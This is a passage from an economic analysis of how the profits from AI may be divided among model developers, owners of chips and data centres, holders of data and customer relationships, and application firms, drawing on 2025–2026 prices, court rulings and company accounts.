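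Their Princeton colleague Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, gives regulation much of the credit for what users gained from railroads and electricity. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railroad mileage, so competition was limited. But the law required railroads to serve everyone at reasonable rates, and they charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who grew a more valuable crop kept the extra income. Electric utilities were regional monopolies that sold power at rates set by the state. Neither industry could see much of what its customers were doing or easily go into business against them. Kshirsagar thinks big cloud companies and their AI partners can do both, and no regulator caps the price they charge per token.

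The history of railroads supports both explanations. Overbuilding and competition hurt the early investors, and regulation later restrained the surviving companies. Lines went bankrupt after the Panic of 1873, but Congress did not pass the Interstate Commerce Act until 1887, and the act had little effect for nearly two decades. Electricity fits Kshirsagar's account best. Fiber and airlines fit Narayanan and Kapur's, since fiber prices collapsed from oversupply, and American airlines' margins have stayed thin even though they have set their own fares since 1978. So competition can hold returns down without regulation, but only while there are enough competitors. If AI ends up with a few owners and no rate regulation, the railroads are a poor guide to how much of the gains users will keep.

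Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, objects that much of the fiber lay unused, while AI data centers struggle to meet demand. This is a fair point about the risk of a crash, but high demand reveals little about long-run margins, since the railroads were also busy when they were earning 15 percent.

A glut of chips might also help users less than the glut of fiber did. Buyers could use the cable of bankrupt telecom companies for decades. CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, also by Kshirsagar, puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, although their owners spread the cost over five or six. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* argues that chips last longer, because those too old for training can still run models. Rising rents on Nvidia's older Hopper chips support that view, at least during a shortage. Open-weight models don't wear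 out, and Kshirsagar suggests that they could be the useful asset left after a bust.

### How much revenue the investment needs

Narayanan and Kapur argue that developers could not make up for thin margins by selling enormous volumes. They start from forecasts that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years would take $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year in profit. At a net margin of 5 percent, the industry would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP.

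Narayanan and Kapur greatly overstate the problem because they count the cost of the same hardware twice. Accountants subtract depreciation, which spreads the cost of chips and buildings over the years they are used, before they arrive at net profit. A company that reports a 5 percent net margin has therefore already covered that year's share of its investment.

Suppose instead that electricity, salaries and other costs take 60 percent of revenue and net profit takes 5 percent. That leaves 35 percent for the hardware, and the required revenue falls to between $2.3 trillion and $4.6 trillion a year. If the other costs take 80 percent, the required revenue is between $5.3 trillion and $10.7 trillion. Using a three-year period instead of five raises the first range to between $3.8 trillion and $7.6 trillion, though buildings and power lines last much longer than chips. The investment total is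 also uncertain, because companies would presumably stop building if the revenue did not appear.

Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, estimate the revenue needed in 2030 at about $1.7 trillion to $2.3 trillion a year. They also cite the consulting firm Bain, which expects revenue to fall $800 billion a year short of what is needed. They get the top of their range by dividing $350 billion of yearly capital needs by a 15 percent return, which is a mistake because a return on invested capital is a percentage of the money invested, not of sales. Their spending forecast was also far too low. They put Bain's forecast of capital spending for 2030 at $250 billion to $300 billion, while the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion in 2026 for the five largest American technology firms alone.

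The more careful figures still run to trillions of dollars a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is only $68 billion a year at that rate. If sales fall far short, investors will bear the loss and customers will have cheap AI for as long as the existing chips last. But prices that cover only running costs won't pay for new chips or for training the next model. Users can keep most of the gains over the long run only if prices stay somewhat above the level Bertrand's model predicts, or if someone with another source of income pays for the models.

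## The case that owners of chips and data centers will collect

Even if a developer charges far more than what it pays for inference, the owners of scarce chips and data centers can leave it with little profit by raising their prices. How far they can raise them depends on who else wants the capacity.

Suppose owners have 100 megawatts of computing capacity to rent out (the industry measures data centers by the power they use), and nobody can add more for three years. Each megawatt costs the owners $10 million a year to provide, including a normal return. A frontier developer could bring in $50 million a year from each megawatt but has enough customers to use only 40. Companies that host open-weight models would take as many megawatts as they could get and could pay up to $15 million a year for each. The owners then charge $15 million, because at a higher price they would lose the hosts and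 60 megawatts would stand idle. The owners earn a scarcity rent of $5 million a year on each megawatt, and the developer keeps $35 million a year on each one it uses.

Suppose a second frontier developer arrives that could pay $40 million, and together the two want more than 100 megawatts. The price rises to about $40 million and the owners' rent to $30 million. The first developer keeps only $10 million, although its revenue hasn't changed. The price depends on what the last customer to get capacity can pay, and the best developer's earnings only set an upper limit.

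### Where the bottlenecks are

Data centers need chips and AI chips need memory, in fixed proportions, so most of the scarcity rent goes to whoever supplies the input that is hardest to get. Earlier in the boom, that input was packaging or power. By March 2026 it was the silicon itself, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026).

TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. Its N3 manufacturing process mainly made phone and PC chips through 2025. Google and AMD were early to use N3 for AI chips, and Nvidia and Amazon followed in 2026. Garicano and Saa-Requejo estimated that AI accounted for 9 percent of N3 output in 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected that share to reach just under 60 percent in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They also expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above full capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand for two years, because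 it has no cleanroom space for more machines.

Taking wafers from phone makers would help only a little. A quarter of the year's N3 smartphone wafers is about 109,000. A gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of Nvidia's new Rubin systems needs about 55,000, according to a figure from Dwarkesh Patel's August interview with Dylan Patel. The diverted wafers would therefore be enough for about two gigawatts, in a year when Dylan Patel expected the world to add 30.

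The next bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate its production. It takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and almost four times in the generation that arrived in 2026. Memory makers used to have a reason to switch production to it because it was more profitable than ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues report that the shortage has made ordinary memory at least about as profitable, which removes that reason. Chip companies will probably have to offer more in their contracts for 2027. Dylan Patel says that memory makers have raised prices quickly while TSMC has raised them very slowly, and that memory makers now capture far more of the value.

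Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit, held back the whole industry earlier in the boom but is now less of a problem. Companies such as Amkor and ASE can do some of the work that only TSMC used to do, and Google and Amazon are adopting a rival method from Intel. A supplier's hold on the industry can weaken fairly quickly when others can do the job.

Nvidia sits between these manufacturers and the data centers. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of company filings, gives costs for IREN, which builds data centers and rents out the chips inside them. IREN bought $5.8 billion of Dell servers with Nvidia chips to fill 200 megawatts for Microsoft, or $29 million a megawatt. The data center itself cost $14 million to $16 million a megawatt, so the servers accounted for about two-thirds of the total.

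Buildings and power are slow to add as well. Dylan Patel says builders must order turbines about two years before they install the chips, and put up the buildings a year before. Some people have bought turbines just to resell them. But many companies can put up a data center and very few can make an advanced chip, so the owner of a powered building is in a strong position mainly when it already has the chips.

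### What compute costs to rent

IREN's costs give a rough estimate of what an owner must collect to earn a normal return. If the servers last five years, the building lasts fifteen, and investors need 10 percent a year, the owner needs about $9.6 million per megawatt each year, not counting electricity and staff. If the servers last only three years, it needs $13.6 million. In Cape Fear Advisors' comparison, the price customers pay depends heavily on how long they commit.

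| How long the customer is bound | Price per megawatt per year | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million | CoreWeave's short contracts |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22 million to $50 million (HSBC estimate) | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google |
| Three years | Over $20 million | IREN's recent contracts |
| Five years | $18.2 million to $18.7 million | Nvidia with IREN |
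| Five years or more | $13.45 million on average | Nscale's contracts |
| Five years | $9.7 million | Microsoft with IREN |

On these figures, Microsoft pays almost no scarcity rent, while CoreWeave's short-term customers pay roughly $30 million a megawatt above a normal return. The comparison is imprecise because the contracts cover different chips, date from different months and don't all measure a megawatt the same way. Part of the premium also compensates owners for the risk of losing a tenant. An owner that rents at $40 million a year for six months and then has no tenant for six months averages $20 million a year.

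Hourly rental prices for single chips rose steeply in 2026. The Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) cites data from the trading platform Ornn showing that Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22 percent in a month. The newer H200 rented for $4.56. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the H200 cost $6.53 by late November, which was already 16 percent below its peak. SpaceX had just cut its price for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

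November was the first month in which most contract prices for Nvidia's top chips, the B300 and GB300, fell. They dropped 10 percent, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of the year, five-year contracts had absorbed nearly all new chips, so the very high short-term prices came from a market with few sales. That market is now getting new supply. SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts, partners of Nvidia are adding more than 600 megawatts, and new American export rules have left about 300 megawatts without tenants. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that prices were falling only for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower connections, and were still rising sharply for large, well-connected groups. Musk has capacity to sell, so he has a reason to play down the fall, but SpaceX's price cut fits his account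 because it brought small customers down to roughly what Anthropic and Google already paid.

Even after the fall, developers are paying more for chips while charging less for tokens. Phillips (2026) concludes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that sustained profits from AI are unlikely any time soon. Parekh reports that between late August and late November, the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose 48 percent while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent. To keep the same gross margin on a newly rented B200, Anthropic would have to get almost three times as many tokens from it. Better software and smaller models can provide some of that increase, but achieving all of it in three months would be hard. Anthropic could avoid needing the full increase only if it had older contracts at lower prices.

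### Dividing 50 million dollars

Dylan Patel puts the usual price of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. Anthropic, he says, has brought in as much as $50 million from a megawatt that serves customers. If the supplier needs $13 million and the developer can bring in $50 million, there is $37 million to bargain over. Let β be the share of it that the supplier wins. The price is then

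p = 13 + β(50 − 13).

If 60 percent of a developer's compute goes to training, as Dylan Patel estimates, and the rest brings in $50 million per megawatt, the average across all its compute is only $20 million per megawatt.

| Price per megawatt | Supplier's share of the gap | Developer keeps, on a megawatt serving customers | Developer keeps, averaged over all its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 million | 0% | $37 million | $7 million |
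| $20 million | 19% | $30 million | $0 |
| $25 million | 32% | $25 million | −$5 million |
| $40 million | 73% | $10 million | −$20 million |

Suppliers therefore need to capture only about a fifth of the gap to take everything a developer has left after paying for training but before paying salaries. A developer can still gain by renting some extra capacity at $40 million if customers are waiting, but it can't pay that price for its whole fleet.

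Under long contracts, developers have kept most of the gap. A typical builder needs a signed contract to show lenders before it can borrow, so it is in a weak position to demand a high price. In return, it can borrow at a lower rate if the customer has strong credit. IREN borrowed at about 7 percent to build for Microsoft and at 9 percent to build for customers with weaker credit. SpaceX and Meta have enough money to build before they look for tenants, which is how SpaceX could charge Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million a megawatt. At the upper figure, SpaceX earns back most of its construction costs in a single year.

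When a contract ends, the supplier can ask for the current price. A developer whose five-year contracts end at different times has to renegotiate only about a fifth of them each year, but developers are growing so fast that they also need many new contracts at current prices. Suppose a developer has one gigawatt at $13 million per megawatt and adds two more within a year at $25 million. Its average cost rises to $21 million per megawatt, just above the break-even price in the table, even though none of its old contracts has ended.

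Renewal can also favor the developer. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market price. Around the same time, brokers said some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Dylan Patel himself expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million a megawatt even at the end of 2027, because builders will still need long contracts to finance it.

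### Why Nvidia and TSMC don't charge more

Nvidia and TSMC ration supply, though they could raise prices until the queues disappeared. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the two companies are trying to enlarge the market now so they can earn more from it later. Very high prices would also encourage customers to find another supplier, and Chiam and colleagues already see signs of this. Samsung has won orders from Tesla and Nvidia, and Intel has the American government's support. A TSMC customer spends years designing a chip for one process, and would hesitate to start if it expected TSMC to take all the profit once the design was finished.

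If a supplier sells a scarce chip cheaply, the buyer collects the scarcity rent. SpaceX paid Nvidia's price and charged its own tenants as much as the shortage allowed. This weakens Garicano and Saa-Requejo's claim that the rents are flowing to TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia, since TSMC and Nvidia leave much of the rent to others. But a supplier that decides who gets chips can ask for things other than a higher price. Nvidia received rights over up to 30 million IREN shares, which the companies' filings value at $793 million and link to the supply of chips.

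### How much of the world's compute developers use

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. Adding xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI had disclosed into the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips and compared this with a world total of about 16 million, assuming that chips enter use three months after they are sold. Assuming a six-month delay would reduce the world total to 12 million and increase OpenAI's share. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both also use their chips to choose posts and advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips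 to others.

For now, most compute goes to customers who earn much less from it than Anthropic does, and those customers set the price, like the hosts in the first example. That may not last. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year, they reach about 40 percent in two and a half years and 80 percent in five. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40 to 50 percent of new capacity in 2027. He thinks that to get 70 percent in 2028 they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt, because they would be outbidding companies like Google and Meta, which have their own profitable uses for the chips. But relying on only two large customers is also a problem for a cloud company, as SpaceX found with its H200s.

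### Ways around the shortage

The usual objection is that high prices will lead to new factories. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that about $6 billion of factory investment is enough to produce a gigawatt of chips every year. At $50 million a megawatt, one gigawatt brings in $50 billion a year, so the incentive to build is enormous even after all the other costs. Dylan Patel agrees but thinks building will take years. The factories need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which need mirrors from Zeiss, and Zeiss has only recently begun planning for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 50 gigawatts in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. On that schedule, owners would have plenty of time to profit from the shortage. But rental prices began to fall in November 2026, long before most of this capacity existed, so owners can't count on shortage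 prices lasting until the factories are finished.

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's prices by designing their own chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using Amazon chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at a single site in Indiana, and Epoch AI puts the company's total at a million or more. These chips threaten Nvidia but hardly threaten its suppliers, because Google's and Amazon's latest designs use the same N3 wafers and kind of memory as Nvidia's. TSMC sells just as many wafers if Google buys those that Nvidia would have used.

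Gains in model efficiency are a more serious problem for owners of compute. If a new model does a job with half as much compute, total demand for compute grows only if customers more than double the number of jobs. So far use has grown very fast, but Phillips reports that growth in spending has slowed sharply as customers move to cheaper models. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told him that the heaviest users are slowing their spending the most. Efficiency can also help owners, because a developer that gets twice as many tokens from a chip can afford to bid more for it, at least until its rivals catch up and token prices fall.

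Huawei's chips won't relieve the shortage soon. China gets less than 10 percent of new AI compute, partly because of export controls, and Dylan Patel expects its own factories to add 5 to 10 gigawatts in 2028. He thinks China could add 50 gigawatts from all sources in 2029, but that if most of the chips were Chinese, they would only match about 20 gigawatts of American chips. Chinese models affect the market more than Chinese chips do. Patel estimates that most leading Chinese developers have only 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026. Yet the Chinese developers' models are not far behind. If that continues, owning far more compute is worth less than current prices imply.

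### If compute becomes plentiful

The economist Pascual Restrepo studies a much later stage in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute, that each kind of work needs only a finite amount, and that the supply of compute keeps growing while the number of workers does not. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy can't grow without, from supplementary work, which it can. As compute expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the rest. In simplified form, output becomes

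Y = A(Q + hL),

where Q is the amount of compute, L the number of workers, h the compute needed to replace one worker, and A the output from each unit of compute. A worker then earns Ah, the value of the compute that could do the same job. Labor's share of income is hL/(Q + hL). If replacing everyone would take 100 units of compute and the economy has 100, workers receive half of all income. With 9,900 units they receive 1 percent. Wages haven't fallen between these two points, but nearly all the growth has gone to compute.

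Almost all income could therefore go to the owners of compute without any of it being rent. Suppose a unit of compute costs $100 to build and loses 20 percent of that value each year, and investors need a return of 10 percent. The owner must charge $30 a year to cover both. If customers are paying $50, other companies build more compute, and in an ordinary market the price falls to $30.

In Restrepo's economy, more building does not reduce what each unit of compute can produce, so the price could stay at $50. Builders would instead compete for money, and interest rates would rise until the normal return was 30 percent. Owners of compute would then earn high returns, but so would anyone with savings to lend. Dylan Patel expects an early version of this before 2030. Meta has recently borrowed at 5 to 6 percent, and he thinks it would willingly pay 8 percent.

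The argument fails if something needed to build computing capacity can't be reproduced. If sites with permission to connect to the grid stay scarce, builders will bid up their price until a new data center earns only a normal return, and the profit above that will go to the site owners.

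## The case that owners of data and customer relationships will collect

Besides chips, a developer needs data to train on and customers willing to use its model in their work. David Teece's *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) explains how the owners of such things can earn more from an invention than the inventor does. When an invention is easy to imitate, rivals soon sell it too, and its price falls. Making and selling it still requires other assets, such as a factory, a sales force or a repair service. Teece calls these complementary assets and expects their owners to take most of the profit if the assets are scarce.

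### How EMI lost the CT scanner

EMI, a British company that sold records and electronics, introduced its CT scanner in the United States in 1973. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner in 1979, but EMI had lost its lead by then, and it left the business two years later. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece puts much of the blame on EMI's lack of a service organization. The scanner was far more complicated than hospitals' usual equipment, so hospitals needed training and support that EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and Technicare already had experience selling to hospitals and a reputation for good service, and they could copy the scanner's main features by studying one. Technicare had overtaken EMI by 1978, and GE soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 another company took over EMI to rescue it.

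Garicano and Saa-Requejo offer a different explanation, that EMI spent all its scanner revenue on staying ahead. American regulation also shrank the market from 1977, when hospitals began to need approval for expensive machines. Model developers could have two of EMI's problems, since they are in a costly research race and other companies already have many of the customers.

To see why scarcity matters, suppose two developers have equally good models for reading X-rays, but only one software company can deliver the results to doctors, because every hospital already uses its system. Hospitals would pay $100 million a year for the service, and running the model costs $20 million. The developers bid against each other until one accepts about $20 million, and the software company keeps the other $80 million, less its own costs. If there were instead one good model and two such software companies,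 the developer would keep most of the money.

Teece calls protection "tight" when a technology is hard to copy, like the formula for Coca-Cola, and "loose" when it is almost impossible to protect. A closed model falls in between because its weights are secret, but a rival doesn't need them if it can train a similar model.

### Three kinds of data

Data gives its owner bargaining power only if developers can't get something similar elsewhere.

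| Data | Who controls it | Prices in 2025 and 2026 | Can a developer replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published works | Publishers, authors and websites | $20 million to $25 million a year for *New York Times* material | Usually, if only one owner refuses |
| Tasks that experts write to order | The supplier, then the developer that buys them | $200 to $2,000 for a typical task | Yes, by ordering from another supplier |
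| Records inside companies | The company | Companies rarely sell them | Often not |

Amazon agreed to pay the first price in 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. That is about 1 percent of the revenue of the newspaper it is paying. Publishers would have more bargaining power if they all refused to sell, but there are thousands of them, and each can gain by selling while the others hold out.

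*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, in The Rio Times, reports that Anthropic settled book authors' claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and that a court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It equals 31 percent of Anthropic's $4.8 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, when revenue reached $17 billion, Anthropic was taking in $1.5 billion every eight days. Anthropic pays SpaceX the same amount for computing capacity about every five weeks.

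But a developer could train on a book for far less than $3,000. The judge in the case had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If a used copy costs $20, a developer could buy all 500,000 books for $10 million, less than 1 percent of the settlement, and then pay to scan them. A second California judge also found fair use, in a case against Meta, but said such copying will often be illegal. If higher courts agree with that warning, authors could demand far more than the price of a used book.

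### What the Ross ruling settled

In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal court in Philadelphia, became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of court opinions, called headnotes. The startup ROSS Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw by answering lawyers' questions with passages from the opinions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that ROSS trained its system on about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several possible answers, and that the contractors who wrote them took many of the questions from headnotes. The court held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that ROSS's copying was not fair use.

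ROSS had argued that its users never saw a headnote, but the court looked at the purpose of the training and found that both services were meant to help researchers find relevant law. ROSS could also have based its questions on the ten million court opinions it already had, which anyone may copy. The court wrote that copying can be justified when it is necessary, but not because it is easier.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. In those courts, a company that trains on protected material to build a direct substitute for it can't defend the copying on the ground that it happens only during training. The court left generative AI for another case. Brinsa thinks courts could still apply the same method to generative AI, and Madigan (2026), writing on behalf of copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should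 Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, says the court's analysis should worry developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court for misapplying the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when there are few other ways to express the idea.

For most publishers, the bigger issue is whether a lost license fee counts as harm. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide ...*, the trial judge found in 2025 that ROSS had harmed a potential market for Westlaw's material as AI training data. At the appeal hearing in June 2026, the two sides argued over whether that market exists, as the law firm Sterne Kessler notes. In Brinsa's account, the appeals court found harm because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw itself. That reasoning is less useful to a novelist, since a chatbot doesn't replace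 a particular novel so directly. Counting lost fees would help many more owners, but the argument is somewhat circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission.

Even a clear right to charge may not be worth much. If writing questions without the headnotes had taken half an hour more per memo, at $60 an hour, the extra work would have cost ROSS $750,000, so ROSS would not have paid more than that for a license. Thomson Reuters probably gained far more by protecting its customer base. Some law firms had already switched to ROSS, which shut down in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

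### Expert work and company records

Developers now improve their models by setting them realistic tasks and grading the results, so they buy tasks, grading rules and copies of office software for models to practice on. In January 2026, Epoch AI published prices based on 18 interviews with people at developers and their suppliers. A copy of a complex program such as Slack costs about $300,000. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion a year on such practice environments.

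Surge, one of the suppliers, has more than $1 billion in revenue, but much of the money in this business must go to the experts who write and check the tasks. Suppliers discard about 70 percent of what they produce, so if a task costs $300 to write, each usable one costs $1,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use. The higher price may only make up for lost sales rather than being a scarcity rent, because a supplier with four or five serious customers could earn about the same by selling the task to each of them.

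A company's own records are harder to replace. In June 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater tested leading models on six tasks that involved picking out relevant documents. The best frontier models were right less than 80 percent of the time, even with instructions from Bridgewater's experts. Bridgewater then trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model on examples that its experts had labeled. Qwen reached 84.7 percent, at about one-fourteenth of the running cost. The test covered only six tasks at one firm, and a frontier model with the same extra training might have done better still. But the result fits Teece's theory well. Bridgewater had data that nobody else could supply and a free model to train on it, so it didn't have to share the gain with a frontier developer.

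### Learning from customers

A developer could overcome this disadvantage by recording which answers its customers accept, correct or abandon, and training its next model on those records. The better model would attract more users, who would produce more records. Google beat Microsoft in search this way, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, but they doubt that frontier developers can do the same to open-weight rivals. By 2008 Google already had far more searches to learn from than Microsoft, and the gap in scale between developers is much smaller.

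Customers also have good reason to forbid developers, by contract, from training on their data. A bank that let a developer learn from its lending decisions would be helping the developer sell the same judgment to other banks. OpenAI trained an early model partly on customers' API requests, but in March 2023 it stopped using such data by default.

Narayanan and Kapur think these restrictions could fail, because a developer needs only one willing customer in each industry. Suppose ten insurers have equally useful claims records. A developer would pay $50 million for the first set but only $5 million for a second, because it would learn little from it. Each insurer then has a reason to sell before the others do, and after the first sale the other nine have lost most of their bargaining power. A firm like Bridgewater faces less of this danger if its experts' judgment differs from its competitors'.

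Garicano and Saa-Requejo think learning from use is most likely to work in programming. A model developer with its own coding tool can see directly how people use it. But Cursor, another coding tool, also turns its users' activity into training tasks, so an application company can benefit in the same way without having built a frontier model.

### Firms that reorganize their work

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the largest gains to go to firms that can reorganize their work around AI. In their example, a tax authority uses a model to find suspicious returns. Officials must still legally justify every decision against a taxpayer and defend it on appeal, so a slightly better model helps them only a little. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also cite the $27 billion that the American government began spending in 2009 to digitize hospital records. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about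 half their day on those records and a quarter of it with patients.

Both examples show that reorganizing work is hard, but they show little about who keeps the profit when it succeeds. Suppose an insurer uses AI to cut the cost of handling a claim from $100 to $60. It keeps the extra $40 for as long as its rivals spend $100. Once they catch up, competition lowers the price of insurance, and policyholders receive most of the saving. The insurer's temporary innovation rent could still last longer than a developer's lead, since an insurer can switch to a better model in a day but may need years to change how its staff work.

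### Five sources of lock-in

Narayanan and Kapur largely agree that the profits are in applying AI, but they expect developers to pursue those profits themselves. ChatGPT already brings in most of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic earned most of its money from its API in early 2026, but its programming tool, Claude Code, was growing very fast. In June it launched Claude Tag, an agent that works with a team somewhat like a colleague. Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur describe five ways AI developers could achieve something similar.

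An AI system becomes harder to replace as it accumulates a company's documents, procedures and past conversations. For now, most of that material is stored in software from companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where AI developers can't easily reach it. AI developers could instead supply the agents that connect these programs, but open standards might make one developer's agents easy to swap for another's.

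Lock-in can also come from outside companies that build on a product, as they did with Windows. AI developers have made little progress toward this kind of lock-in. OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT was unsuccessful, and Claude's plugins are still too limited to keep customers from leaving.

Long contracts, prepaid credits and minimum spending commitments make leaving expensive, though large customers can insist, before they sign, on the right to move their data. Bundling is more powerful because the AI seems to cost nothing extra, as when Microsoft includes Copilot in its office software and Google includes Gemini in Workspace. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable office software to bundle, so they are in much the same position as EMI when it faced GE.

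Habit is a fourth source. People lose skills they no longer practice, and they learn the quirks of one supplier's product. Some become attached to a particular model, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested. Buyers also tend to stay with a supplier they trust when they can't judge the quality of the work even afterward, as with much legal advice.

The last of the five is charging for results, for example a fee for each customer complaint an agent resolves. This doesn't hold customers by itself, but it lets a developer collect more from those who can't easily leave. But results are hard to measure. A customer could put several problems into one complaint, and a developer could close complaints without fixing anything.

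### Is this still a rent on the weights?

If leaving would cost a customer S and it expects to stay for T years, its supplier can charge up to S/T a year more than an equally good rival. A customer that would have to spend $600,000 to leave, and plans to stay for three years, can therefore end up paying an extra $200,000 a year. Suppliers competing for the contract know this in advance, so each would be willing to offer up to $600,000 in discounts or free engineering. The extra income is then a quasi-rent, because it only repays the cost of winning the customer. Microsoft can win AI business more cheaply from the companies it already serves, so part of what it earns may be a true rent, but one that comes from its existing customer relationships.

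When a developer sells its own application, its weights contribute only the profit it would lose by using someone else's model. Suppose a developer charges $100 for a coding agent and spends $30 on inference, which leaves $70. With an open-weight model, customers would pay only $80 and inference would cost $20, leaving $60. The developer's accounts would show only the $70, but $10 of it comes from the weights and $60 from the application and its customers, before the cost of building and selling the application.

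A developer can increase the value of its weights by keeping its best model for its own products. Narayanan and Kapur cite AI researcher Nathan Lambert's prediction that developers will let their API businesses decay to protect higher-margin products. Other application companies would then have to use weaker models and would lose some customers. If those customers found it hard to switch back, the developer could keep collecting income it won with better weights even after its competitors caught up.

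## Who is earning what in 2026

Company accounts are the first check on these four answers, though they show only how much a company earned, not which asset produced the earnings. The chip and cloud figures in the table come from the companies' own reports for autumn 2025, a year before Anthropic's latest results, so they leave out most of the 2026 shortage.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin | Accounting difference |
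|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Aug–Oct 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73% | 63% | Other firms own the factories |
| TSMC | Jul–Sep 2025 | $33.1 billion | 59% | 51% | Includes phone and PC chips |
| SK Hynix | Jul–Sep 2025 | About $18 billion | 57% | 47% | Includes ordinary memory |
| Amazon's cloud, AWS | Jul–Sep 2025 | $33.0 billion | Not reported | 35% | One division of Amazon |
| Google Cloud | Jul–Sep 2025 | $15.2 billion | Not reported | 24% | Leaves out shared AI research |
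| Microsoft | Jul–Sep 2025 | $77.7 billion | 69% | 49% | Whole company, including Office |
| Anthropic | Apr–Jun 2026 | $11.6 billion | 60s to over 70% (estimates) | 8% | Counts the clouds' cut as revenue |
| Anthropic | Jul–Sep 2026 | $17.0 billion | Not reported | −3% | Same |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | About 30% (estimate, late 2025) | −160% | Counts only its own share of sales through Microsoft |
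| Zhipu | Jan–Jun 2025 | About $27 million | 50% | Below −700% | From its prospectus |
| MiniMax | Jan–Sep 2025 | $53 million | 23% | Below −300% | From its prospectus |

Nvidia's operating profit in those three months was $36 billion, almost three times OpenAI's revenue for the whole year. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion between July and September 2025 and spent about $2 billion on compute. So in late 2025 suppliers were earning the profits, and the makers of chips and memory had higher margins than the cloud divisions of Amazon and Google. Renting out servers did not guarantee good profits even in the spring of 2026, when Oracle and CoreWeave both earned less from it than investors had expected, according to *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026).

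Only part of these margins is rent. If a chipmaker needs a dollar's worth of factories for each dollar of yearly sales, and its investors require a 10 percent return, then 10 cents of its 51-cent operating profit on each dollar of sales is a normal return. Nvidia needs far less equipment, so more of its margin is likely to be rent. Google Cloud's margin overstates its profitability because Google sells its Gemini models through the cloud division but charges shared AI research to the parent company, where such costs reached $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

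The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and that close to half of that went to Microsoft. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

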